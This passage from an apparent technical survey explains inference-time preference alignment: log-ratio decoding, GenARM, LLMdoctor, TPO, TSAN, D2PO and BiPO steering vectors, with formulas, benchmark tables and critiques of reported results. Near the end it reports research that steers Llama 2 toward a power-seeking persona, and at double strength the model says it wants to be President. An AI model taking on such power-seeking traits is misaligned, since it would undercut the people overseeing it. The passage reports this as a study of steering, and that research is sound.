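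| Answer | Small, before | Small, after | Large, frozen | Whole-answer target | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's 42 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| It's 41 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sorry. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For the small model, starting with "It's" has the same value as starting with "Sorry", so tuning doesn't change the first token's probabilities. For the large model, "It's" has the higher value, because the products after it, 0.9 × 1.6 and 0.1 × 0.4, add up to 1.48, while the single product after "Sorry" is 1. The whole-answer target therefore moves probability towards "It's". The token-by-token rule loses this difference when it divides by 1.48 at the second token, so the probability of "It's" stays at one half. With β = 1, the rule achieves about three fifths of the possible gain in DPO's objective.

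The probability of an answer under the rule is its weight in the whole-answer target divided by the product of the $Z(s)$ at each step of the answer. The rule and the target give the same distribution exactly when that product is the same for every answer. This holds for answers of one token. It also holds when the large model is the small untuned model and $w=1$, because every $Z(s)$ is then 1 and the rule reproduces the tuned model.

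It generally fails for other values of $w$, even with a single pair of models. If the small untuned model replaces the large model and $w=2$, the sum after "It's" is 1.36. The target then starts with "It's" 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rule. Decoding-time realignment therefore approximates retraining with another β, for much the same reason that RLG does for images.

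A sampler could correct the error by drawing several answers with the rule and then picking one with probability proportional to the product of its $Z(s)$ values, which it has already computed. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches the whole-answer target. For long answers, however, a few draws may carry nearly all the weight, so the correction could require many draws.

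### GenARM and the problem of unfinished answers

The log-ratio takes two small models. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025, use only one. They define the reward of an answer as its log-probability under a language model $\pi_r$, which makes it a sum over tokens, and train that model on preference pairs with

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_w\mid c)-\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_l\mid c)\Big).$$

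This is DPO's loss without the reference model. Dropping it does not restrict which rewards the model can represent, because $e^{r}$, divided by its sum over all answers, is itself a probability distribution that a language model could in principle learn. At each step, the sampler draws the next token from

$$\pi(v\mid s)\propto\pi_L(v\mid s)\,\pi_r(v\mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

The paper derives this rule from DPO's target for whole answers. But the target normalises once, while the rule normalises at every token, so the two differ here as well. Suppose that in the arithmetic example the rewards are the logarithms of the small pair's ratios, that $\pi_r$ has learned them exactly, and that β = 1. Answers sampled with the rule then start with "It's" 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent under the target.

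Leaving out the reference model can also sharpen the sampling distribution. If $\pi_r$ were an exact copy of the frozen model, a log-ratio would be zero and change nothing, but GenARM's rule with β = 1 would square every probability, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Part of GenARM's improvement might therefore come from sharper sampling rather than from preferences. Guiding the frozen model with an untuned copy of itself would show how much.

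GenARM was designed to fix a weakness of methods that use ordinary reward models. These models learn from complete answers, so their ratings of partial sentences may mean little. For example, "Mixing these two cleaners is" could continue with "dangerous" or "fine", but a rating of the words so far can't depend on which word follows. An autoregressive reward model learns to assign a reward to every token while training on complete answers, and the sampler can get these rewards in one pass.

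*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with several such methods and its own. All started from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and GPT-4o judged their answers to 300 prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. ARGS uses a reward model meant for whole answers to rate the unfinished text with each of ten candidate tokens, and adds that rating to the token's score. CARDS accepts or rejects segments of text, here 16 tokens long, and Transfer-Q estimates the value of each candidate token.

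| Method, against DPO | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.5 | 3.4 | 72.1 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.3 | 4.1 | 64.6 |
| CARDS | 38.3 | 6.5 | 55.2 |
| GenARM | 49.6 | 5.3 | 45.1 |
| LLMdoctor | 57.8 | 6.4 | 35.8 |

ARGS does worst, which fits the argument about unfinished answers, although the methods differ in other ways too. In another experiment, the team had to cut ARGS's reward weight from 1.5 to 0.4 to keep the text coherent. GenARM scores 52.3 per cent against DPO when ties count as half a win, but with 300 prompts the margin of error is 5 to 6 percentage points either way, so its lead could be due to chance. The paper reports errors of only about 0.3 points, which can't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

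Xu and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At the largest size, GenARM closed most of the gap between the supervised model and its DPO-trained version without training the 70-billion-parameter model.

### How LLMdoctor turns pairs into token rewards

In GenARM, one label has to settle the rewards of every token in two answers, and a harmless "the" may receive credit because it appeared in the winner. Shen and colleagues try to find the tokens that matter before any training begins. They give the frozen model two different instructions. One asks for helpful, thorough answers, and the other sets up a persona called LazyBot, which loses points for every explanation or example. For each token of an existing answer, they measure the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under the two instructions, divide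 by the average difference in that answer to get $\hat\Delta_t$, and compute

$$S_t=\tanh(\hat\Delta_t/0.5).$$

Tokens with $S_t$ above 0.5 receive the reward $+S_t$ if the answer won its comparison and $-S_t$ if it lost. All other tokens receive zero.

These settings are less selective than they sound, because any token whose difference exceeds about 27 per cent of the average passes the threshold, and every token above the average gets a reward between 0.96 and 1. The absolute value also discards the direction of the difference, so an evasive phrase typical of LazyBot gets a positive reward in a winning answer, just as a useful example does.

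A smaller model then learns from these rewards. Its training loss comes from generative flow networks, which are trained to sample outputs with probability proportional to their reward instead of only producing the best one. Each prefix of an answer has a flow, which is the product of a score based on the token rewards and a value that the small model learns. The loss compares the small model's log-probability for every stretch of text in a training answer with the change in log-flow from the start of that stretch to its end. An answer of 100 tokens contains 5,050 such stretches, which gives a dense training signal, though all of it derives from one human label and the frozen model's probabilities. A second loss term makes the learned value higher after a preferred token than after a less preferred one.

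LLMdoctor's sampler multiplies the frozen model's token probabilities by the small model's raised to the power 0.8. This is GenARM's rule with a different exponent. LLMdoctor uses preference pairs, but not DPO's loss or an implicit reward in DPO's sense.

Counting ties as half a win, LLMdoctor scored 61.0 per cent against DPO and 62.1 per cent against GenARM, and both results are outside the margin of error. However, the default exponent of 0.8 did best in trials on the test set itself, so these scores may be slightly too high. Replacing the flow-based training with simple regression on log-probability differences lowered the score against DPO to 52.8 per cent, about the same as GenARM's. Most of the advantage therefore appears to come from how the small model is trained.

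On AlpacaEval 2, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, guided by a 7-billion-parameter model, reached a length-corrected win rate of 82.5 per cent against answers from the supervised 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. Full DPO training of the large model gave 82.0 per cent. The difference corresponds to about four of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so the two methods tied, which is a good result for guidance because it never trains the large model.

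Shen and colleagues also argue that imitating the small model limits how well the large model can perform under earlier methods. Their proof covers only the limit of infinite guidance strength, where the sampler always picks the token the small model scores highest. LLMdoctor's own rule behaves the same way in that limit. At moderate strength, the large model still influences which token is chosen, as the mushroom example shows. Their claim that LLMdoctor preserves diversity is hard to assess because the paper reports the diversity of the same configuration as 0.47 in one place and 0.88 in another.

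### What the log-ratio measures

Under DPO's derivation, the log-ratio of the probabilities from any two language models with the same vocabulary is an implicit reward that encodes some set of preferences. Whether those preferences resemble a person's depends on how the two models differ.

In-Context DPO, which Song, Fan and colleagues published in 2024, gets both from a single frozen model. It puts demonstrations $d$ of good answers, written by a better-aligned model, in front of the prompt $c$, samples several candidates, and returns the one with the highest score

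$$\log\pi(y\mid d,c)-\log\pi(y\mid c).$$

The model with demonstrations takes the place of the tuned model. The paper reports that this method performs better than two other methods that don't use fine-tuning, and is competitive with supervised fine-tuning through small adapters.

Bayes' rule shows what this score measures. If the model's probabilities were consistent with one joint distribution over demonstrations, prompts and answers, the score would equal

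$$\log\frac{p(d\mid c,y)}{p(d\mid c)},$$

which is how much more probable the demonstrations become once the answer is known. An answer scores well if it looks like a companion to the demonstrations. When they are all polite and accurate, the score favours politeness and accuracy. When they also happen to be bullet lists, it favours bullet lists. No loser is involved, so nothing separates the features that made the demonstrations good from those they merely share.

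Preference pairs could help here. Conditioning the first term on a set of winners and the second on the losers for the same prompts would roughly cancel the features common to both. LLMdoctor's two instructions make a similar contrast, but its instructions define what is good, and the human labels supply only the sign. The score in In-Context DPO also applies to whole candidates. Used token by token with $w=1$, it would reproduce the model with the demonstrations in its context.

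*Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested log-ratios as judges of finished answers, using 221 pairs of models on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the answer that people verified as better. In DPO's theory, the tuned model's probability is divided by that of the exact model from which training started. But in a series of models trained by repeated rounds of DPO, dividing by the original base model worked better than dividing by the previous round. Across all the pairs, accuracy rose with the gap in quality between the two models and was close to chance when there was no gap. The method also worked with models that were not tuned with DPO. For decoding, this suggests trying a weaker model in the denominator, though RewardBench doesn't test unfinished text. A ratio taken against a base model will also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning, such as learned answer formats.

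The other study, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found that implicit reward was biased towards length. When a DPO-trained model's own answers were ranked by implicit reward, the top-ranked answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the bottom-ranked ones. After 0.023 per character was subtracted from the reward, the top-ranked answers were on average 21 characters shorter. A large model that follows such a reward would presumably become wordy too. In token-by-token decoding, penalising each additional token amounts to raising the probability of the end-of-answer token.

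### Requirements and costs

Combining probabilities requires the large model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, or at least for the likely ones. Many commercial interfaces return only a few of them or none. The models must also share a vocabulary. If one splits "mushroom" into two tokens and the other treats it as one, their probabilities can't be multiplied token by token. Weak-to-strong search avoids both requirements because the small models score finished pieces of text, which they can split with their own tokenizers.

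The extra computation depends on the models' sizes, since the computation per token in a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Two 7-billion-parameter models add about 20 per cent to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter one, and GenARM's single reward model adds about 10 per cent. When all the models are the same size, the log-ratio triples the computation and GenARM doubles it. The number of reward models also grows with the number of preferences. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note this extra computation in *PARM*, and add that separately trained reward models can lead to text that departs from the balance of preferences the user asked for. They train a single reward model that takes into account the weight the user gives each preference, and *UniARM* (2026) develops this approach further.

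Ratios of small probabilities can also be unreliable. If tuning raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the small model, the ratio is 100, and if the large model gives that token a probability of 0.002, its weight becomes 0.2. At such low probabilities the ratio may be little more than estimation error. Mitchell and colleagues tested a safeguard that drops the ratio for improbable tokens, which also discards any real preference for a rare word.

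## Test-time Preference Optimization revises answers through written criticism

Test-time Preference Optimization (TPO) needs only the text of a model's answers, whereas combining token probabilities requires access that many commercial interfaces don't give. In TPO, a frozen language model compares its own best and worst answers to a prompt, writes down why one is better, and rewrites the best one accordingly. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as a way to get the benefits of preference training without updating the model's weights.

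### One round, step by step

1. Sample N answers, usually five, and have a reward model rate each one. Store the answers and their ratings in a cache.
2. Take the highest-rated answer in the cache as the winner and the lowest-rated one as the loser.
3. Give the model the prompt and both answers, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". Ask it to analyse their strengths and weaknesses and explain the choice.
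4. Ask the model to turn this comparison into instructions for improving the winner.
5. Ask for N new answers that follow the instructions, rate them and add them to the cache.
6. Repeat from step 2. After the last round, return the highest-rated answer in the cache.

With five answers per round and two rounds, the model writes 15 answers, two comparisons and two sets of instructions. The invented example below shows one round with three answers at a time, for the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?"

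| Step | Text | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Seven minutes. | 0.3 |
| | It depends on the egg. | −2.0 |
| | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one. | 1.2 |
| Comparison | The winner gives a time for each result. The loser gives no time at all. | |
| Instructions | Explain when to start timing and how to stop the egg cooking afterwards. | |
| New answers | Lower the egg into boiling water. Take it out after seven minutes for a soft yolk or ten for a firm one, then cool it in cold water. | 2.1 |
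| | Seven minutes for soft, ten for firm, once the water boils. | 1.5 |
| | Eggs are a versatile food, and timing matters a great deal. | −0.4 |

The first of the new answers becomes the next winner. The loser is still "It depends on the egg", because the cache keeps old answers and no newer answer has a lower rating. The next comparison may therefore focus on a fault the winner no longer has. A loser from the latest round might reveal more about what is left to improve.

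### A loss, a gradient and an update in words

Li and colleagues built TPO on TextGrad, a software framework that describes this kind of revision in the vocabulary of gradient descent.

| Step | Training a network | TPO |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A number that measures the error | The written comparison |
| Gradient | The direction in which the loss rises fastest | The instructions |
| Update | A small change to the weights, against the gradient | New answers that follow the instructions |

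In training, a small enough step against the gradient of a smooth loss lowers that loss. TPO's written instructions come with no such guarantee. The model samples them at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run may produce different ones, and there is no step size to reduce if they make the answer worse. The average rating of each round's new answers can fall, although the rating of the best answer in the cache can't, because TPO keeps its old answers. Best-of-N's top rating likewise can't fall as more samples are added.

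TPO also has no β and no penalty for leaving the reference model's distribution. The frozen model writes every answer, which usually keeps the text fluent, but the revision prompts change which answers it writes, as in MEMETRON. Suppose the instructions make each token of a 300-token answer typically 1.2 times as probable as it was under the original prompt. The KL divergence is then about 55 (300 × log 1.2). Best-of-15 can't make any answer more than 15 times as probable, so its divergence is at most log 15, or about 2.7. A few rounds of criticism can therefore move the answers much further from the reference distribution than selection can, which may make them better or worse.

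Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the gradient analogy on a related task, using written feedback to improve one set of standing instructions for many questions. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. They found no significant loss of accuracy when the answer keys were wrong, although wrong keys should have done serious damage if feedback behaved like a gradient. Training for 100 steps on 30 questions did not cause overfitting either. Asking directly for better instructions, without a separate "gradient" step, was significantly worse only on the logic puzzles, and only when the researchers accepted each new version without checking it on separate questions. The experiments cover one model and could have missed small effects.

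They think the most likely explanation is that feedback mainly improves the format of answers and general working habits. One successful set of instructions for the logic puzzles told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because every puzzle had a definite answer. That claim was false and came from a mistaken criticism, but the instructions still raised the score because "unknown" was rarely correct.

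*STEVE* (2026) reports a different problem with this kind of feedback. One round of feedback on failed answers improved accuracy, but a round on correct answers sharply reduced it. TPO always prompts the model to improve its best answer, which may already be correct. The cache limits the damage if the reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect revision.

### The model has to guess why an answer won

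The reward can be a black box because TPO uses it only to choose answers, and the comparison prompt doesn't contain the ratings. Any judge that can pick the best and worst answers could replace it, such as a customer or a program that counts characters. If a consistent judge compares only two answers at a time, two rounds of five answers take at most 19 comparisons.

Picking the best and worst of five answers conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, and the judge gives no reasons. Most of the criticism must therefore come from the frozen model's existing criteria for a good answer. This works when the judge uses the same criteria, but if the judge's preferences are more unusual, the model has to infer the reason for the choice from two texts that differ in many ways.

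One example published by Li and colleagues shows how such a guess can go wrong. The user asked whether there were any AI tools for 2D animation. The winner listed seven programs but described four of them without mentioning AI. The loser listed five and gave an AI feature for each. The model's comparison listed wider choice as a strength of the winner and, wrongly, a lack of detail as a weakness of the loser. Its instructions for the revision were to group the programs and add prices, pros and cons, and system requirements. The revised answer included prices and looks more thorough, but it kept all four doubtful programs, which were the main fault and which the criticism had not addressed.

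### Results on Llama and Mistral models

The main test starts from Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which was trained on example answers but not on preferences, and which Li and colleagues call unaligned. They compare it with Meta's own chat version, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and with a version they trained using DPO. To make the DPO pairs, they sampled five answers per prompt and used the reward model FsfairX to pick the best and worst. TPO also uses FsfairX, so the comparison tests whether the same reward model's preferences help more when they are trained into the weights or supplied in the context.

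Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over those of a GPT-4 model. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones that sound unsafe. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
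| Llama DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |
| Llama SFT + TPO, 2 rounds of 5 | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama SFT + TPO, 5 rounds of 20 | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama Instruct + TPO, 2 rounds of 5 | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 89.6 | 71.6 |
| Mistral Small (22B) | 45.7 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 87.1 | 57.6 |
| Mistral Small + TPO, 2 rounds of 5 | 53.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 90.7 | 62.2 |

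After two rounds, the unaligned model beats the DPO version on all five measures and Instruct on four. The exception is the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate. TPO raised the raw win rate by 23.7 points but the corrected one by only 5.2, so much of the raw gain probably comes from longer answers. The Arena-Hard figures, which have no such correction, may also be inflated. With five rounds of 20 responses each, the model also beats Instruct on the corrected rate, but by less than one point, or about seven of the 805 prompts.

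Length is a less plausible explanation for the gain in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. But the model with TPO had 15 attempts and a reward model to choose among them, while Instruct had only one. Best-of-15 sampling with Instruct would have been a fairer comparison.

Two further benchmarks, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, are scored by average FsfairX rating, which TPO was used to raise. These scores are informative for a run in which TPO instead used a reward model from the Tülu 3 project. In that run, the unaligned model's FsfairX rating on HH-RLHF rose from −4.1 to 0.1, compared with −0.6 when TPO used FsfairX itself. The revisions therefore did not just exploit a quirk of one reward model, although both models could give higher ratings to long answers.

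### Without the loser, or without the criticism

To test whether seeing a rejected answer alongside the best one helps, Li and colleagues ran a version called revision, in which the model criticises and improves the best answer alone. For the unaligned model, ratings rose in both versions, but were higher with TPO from the second round. The first round brought the largest gain, so most of the improvement seems not to need a rejected answer. For the models that already had preference training, revision helped little and TPO helped clearly more. Revision removes both the rejected text and the information that one answer beat another, so the test can't separate their effects. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, while still selecting the final answer by its rating, would do so.

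Without any criticism, TPO reduces to best-of-N sampling. GPT-4 compared answers from two rounds of TPO, with five answers each, with the best of 30 and the best of 60 answers, using samples of 100 prompts. Li and colleagues give the win rates by benchmark on their conference poster.

| TPO's win rate (%) against | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | HH-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
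| Best of 60 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 57.5 |

With 100 prompts per benchmark, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The pattern still favours TPO, which generated only 15 answers. However, a judge biased towards longer answers would also favour TPO, and these win rates are not corrected for length.

Running more rounds can also make up for sampling fewer answers per round. Four rounds of five answers reached about the same rating as two rounds of 15, with 25 answers in total instead of 45. The rounds have to run one after another, so the user waits longer.

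### Computation and weaker models

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes 9.3 PFLOPs per prompt, where one PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. Training the DPO model took about 72,840 PFLOPs, which TPO would match after about 7,800 prompts. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, 9.3 PFLOPs is enough for about 66,000 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model, well above what 19 short texts would need.

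TPO failed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose new answers on HH-RLHF received lower average ratings with each round. Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of skill in following instructions to use criticism, and suggest that training small models for this task might help. Because of the cache, a user of the small model would still get an answer rated at least as highly as the best first attempt, but the extra rounds would mostly be wasted.

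### Merging several good answers

TPO improves one answer at a time, even if another has a better opening or a clearer example. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) introduces TSAN, a method that tries to combine the strengths of several answers. The model writes an analysis of the four highest-rated answers and is then prompted to use that analysis to merge them. Next, it criticises the merged answer and writes four new versions. The reward model rates everything, and the top four go into the next round.

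The name comes from self-attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens into an average, using numerical weights that add up to 1. In TSAN, a written analysis replaces the weighted average, and the model may or may not follow that analysis when it merges the answers. Ratings still select the answers, but TSAN does not pair a preferred answer with a rejected one.

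The comparison with TPO uses the same unaligned Llama model and gpt-oss 20B, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI. TPO and TSAN both run for five rounds. Arena-Hard 2 is a harder version of the earlier benchmark.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard 2 | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama SFT | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 75.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama Instruct | 21.7 | 18.2 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 24.0 |
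| Llama SFT + TPO | 18.3 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 |
| Llama SFT + TSAN | 18.6 | 17.1 | 8.5 | 78.8 | 28.2 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 61.6 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 96.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B + TPO | 63.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B + TSAN | 67.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 97.6 |

Mo and colleagues claim that TSAN outperforms Instruct and TPO. With the Llama model, TSAN beats each on only three of these five measures, and its lead over TPO on the corrected AlpacaEval score amounts to about two prompts. With gpt-oss 20B, TSAN beats both on all five.

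The Llama baselines are also suspiciously low. The unaligned model solved 61.8 per cent of MATH-500 in Li and colleagues' test but 22.0 per cent in Mo and colleagues' test. Mo and colleagues compressed the Llama models to four bits per weight, but that normally reduces accuracy far less. Mistral Small, which they do not list as compressed, dropped from 57.6 to 27.6 per cent. Something else in the set-up probably lowered the scores, and part of TSAN's gain may come from fixing that problem.

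Other results raise similar doubts. On Qwen-3-Plus, which Mo and colleagues used through an API, TSAN raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 68.4 to 71.7 per cent but lowered the corrected rate from 65.1 to 57.6. The average rating on HH-RLHF fell from 2.47 to 1.96. TSAN returns the highest-rated of all its answers, including the first attempts, so the rating should not fall if both runs used the same settings.

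One published example shows how answers can drift when nothing constrains them. After the merge, the answer contains headings from the analysis, such as "Key Features Summary", and several sentences have lost their commas and conjunctions. Some of these faults remain in the next round's answers.

TSAN takes 11.78 PFLOPs per prompt, 27 per cent more than the estimate for TPO. Mo and colleagues report that TSAN improved the ratings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with which TPO failed. They suggest that analysing concrete answers is easier for a small model than following abstract criticism. That is plausible, but the rating curves for the two methods may not be comparable. TPO's curve shows the average rating of each round's new answers, which can fall from one round to the next. If TSAN's curve shows the best answer so far, it could never fall.

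### Tests by other teams

The gpt-oss results cover a newer model than those Li and colleagues used, but they come from a team with a competing method. On this model, TPO raised the corrected AlpacaEval score by only 2.3 points and lowered the mathematics score by one point, though the frozen model already solved 96 per cent of the mathematics problems.

*∇-Reasoner* (2026) tested TPO on mathematics with two rounds of two answers each. TPO solved 77.6 per cent of MATH-500 and 55.9 per cent of problems from the AMC competitions, but 6.7 and 11.1 per cent of the much harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. These figures appear to be for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. On that model, the paper's own method, which uses real gradients while the model is answering, reached 80.4 per cent on MATH-500 and 56.8 per cent on AMC. Two answers per round leave the reward model little to choose from, so this is a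 weak version of TPO. There seems to be no independent test of TPO on a model released in 2026.

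## Learning sampler settings or steering vectors from preferences

TPO starts a new search for every prompt. A developer can instead train a small control once, on many preference pairs, and reuse it for every later output while the model stays frozen. The control can be a list of sampler settings for an image generator or a steering vector for a language model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the sampler adds to the model's internal state during generation.

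### D2PO tunes the time steps and the guidance

When a diffusion sampler takes only four to seven steps, its settings have a large effect on the image. *D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) tunes the guidance strength at each step and the time-step schedule, which sets the sampler's noise levels. It also lets the noise level given to the network differ from the one in the solver's formula. The solver's coefficients and the network's weights stay fixed, so a four-step sampler has only about a dozen numbers to learn. *Parallel Diffusion Solver via Residual Dirichlet Policy Optimization* (2025) learns weights inside the solver as well, but uses policy optimisation instead of DPO's loss.

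D2PO makes a new preference pair at every training step.

1. Run the sampler with its current settings and $N$ steps to get an image $x$.
2. Insert extra noise levels between the existing ones and run the same solver from the same starting noise with $2N$ steps. The result is the winner, $x_w$.
3. Degrade $x$, for example with a filter that removes fine detail. The result is the loser, $x_l$.

The paper's introduction describes the loser as the fast image, but its algorithm uses the degraded copy. No person or reward model compares the images. The method assumes that more steps improve an image and that blurring degrades it. The pairs change during training because both images depend on the current settings. Kim and colleagues chose this approach over a fixed teacher, a slower sampler whose images the fast one learns to copy, because a perfect copy would still contain the teacher's errors.

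DPO's loss needs probabilities, but a deterministic sampler produces only one image from a given starting noise. D2PO therefore substitutes a distribution that gives an image $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-d(y,x))$, where $d$ is a distance. The normalising constant cancels, as in DPO. With $x_{\text{ref}}$ for the image from a reference sampler, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[d(x_w,x_{\text{ref}})-d(x_w,x)-d(x_l,x_{\text{ref}})+d(x_l,x)\big]\Big).$$

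To compute $d$, the method adds the same noise to both images and takes the squared difference between the network's two noise predictions. Training requires differentiating through the whole sampler.

As in TTPO, the sampler doesn't draw from the substitute distribution, so the loss has a different target from DPO's. The reference also changes during training. It takes on the learned schedule after every epoch (one pass through the training prompts), and its guidance strengths are a moving average of the learned ones. β therefore doesn't keep the settings near their original values.

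A simpler distance shows what the loss rewards. If $d$ were the squared difference between pixels, the loss would push the image in the direction

$$x_w-x_l=(x_w-x)+(x-x_l).$$

The first part corrects errors from taking too few steps. The second is the fine detail that the filter removed. It sharpens the image and would remain even if the solver made no errors. Kim and colleagues' theoretical argument covers only the first part. If doubling the steps divides the error by $2^k$, the gap between the two runs is at least $1-2^{-k}$ times the true error, so closing the gap reduces the error. They did not test a version without the loser, which would have shown how much the sharpening contributes.

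### Results from four to seven steps

Kim and colleagues trained on 400 prompts and generated 30,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.5 for each test. Their main comparison is with LD3, which learns a schedule from a fixed teacher. Because LD3 normally uses only 25 prompts, they also tested it with 16 times as much data and training and a stronger teacher. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. These results are for the iPNDM solver.

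| Steps | HPSv2: LD3 | LD3, more training | D2PO | FID: LD3 | LD3, more training | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2191 | 0.2146 | 0.2237 | 17.60 | 21.34 | 15.69 |
| 5 | 0.2346 | 0.2361 | 0.2385 | 13.59 | 14.89 | 13.38 |
| 6 | 0.2375 | 0.2463 | 0.2482 | 13.10 | 13.46 | 13.54 |
| 7 | 0.2434 | 0.2502 | 0.2513 | 12.41 | 13.15 | 12.71 |

D2PO's advantage is clearest at four steps, where it had the best FID with all three solvers tested. Extra training made LD3 worse at four steps, which supports the argument against copying a much slower teacher. At six and seven steps, extra training closed more than 80 per cent of LD3's HPSv2 gap to D2PO, so much of D2PO's lead over standard LD3 could come from more training.

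At seven steps, D2PO had the worst FID of the four methods in the main comparison with every solver, though it had the best HPSv2 score and aesthetic rating. Kim and colleagues see this as the expected result of optimising for preference instead of similarity to real photographs. Sharpening might also explain it. In a blind study of 30 prompts at seven steps, D2PO received 60 per cent of the votes, LD3 28 per cent and an older method, GITS, 12 per cent. People seem to prefer D2PO's images, although the study apparently used LD3 without the extra training.

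The gains also carried over to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where D2PO reduced FID at six steps from 48.95 with LD3 to 33.64.

Because there are so few numbers to tune, a developer could also search for good settings without derivatives, using file size or a person's choices as the reward. The available evidence suggests this would be harder. On ImageNet at four steps, CMA-ES, a standard black-box search, reached an FID of 20.01 with the same settings and distance, while D2PO reached 7.28.

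### BiPO trains a steering vector with DPO's loss

Inside a language model, each token has an activation, a list of numbers that every layer updates and passes on. A steering vector $v$ is added to these activations at one layer. Earlier methods computed it by averaging the difference in activations between prompts that end in opposite answers. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a model steered this way often wrote text that contradicted the answer it was supposed to favour. Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector on complete answers instead.

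Write $\pi_v$ for the frozen model with the vector added and $\pi_0$ for the model without it. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_w\mid c)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid c)}-d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_l\mid c)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid c)}\right),$$

where $d$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When $d=1$, this is DPO's loss with the vector in place of the weights. When $d=-1$, training subtracts the vector and swaps the winner and the loser, so that the reversed vector produces the opposite behaviour.

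This follows DPO much more closely than MIRA-DPO or D2PO does. The steered model assigns a real probability to every answer, both answers share one reference model, and $\log Z$ cancels. For $d=1$, the main limitation is that one vector can produce only a small family of distributions, which may not include the target.

Training in both directions may add little. Reversing the sign of a small vector also reverses its effect on the log-probabilities, but the factor $d$ outside the logarithms cancels this reversal, so both directions give nearly the same gradient. Kurzeja and a co-author tested BiPO on Google's Gemini 1.5 models and found that the ordinary DPO loss worked about as well.

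Cao and colleagues added the vector at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat, at every token position. They used β = 0.1 and between 307 and 642 training questions for each of four personas, such as power-seeking. GPT-4 then rated how strongly the answers showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average for power-seeking was 1.67 without the vector, 2.38 with it and 1.20 with it subtracted. When asked whether it would like to be President of the United States, the model politely avoided the question with the vector at normal strength and answered "Yes" at double strength. For a very small vector, doubling the strength has roughly the same effect as halving β, but this stops being true as the vector grows.

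BiPO gave a wider range of power-seeking than fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices that are added to the frozen weights. Reversing the sign of the LoRA matrices did not reverse the trait. However, the vector was trained for 20 epochs and LoRA for only two, and only the vector's training included the reversed direction.

Kurzeja's tests show how much the value of steering vectors depends on what they are compared with. On an early version of Gemini 1.5, steering vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by more than 10 percentage points. On an updated version, the vector scored 92.6 per cent, but putting 256 examples in the prompt scored 95 per cent. LoRA fine-tuning did at least as well as the examples, and the team ended the project.

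### RePS drops the reference model

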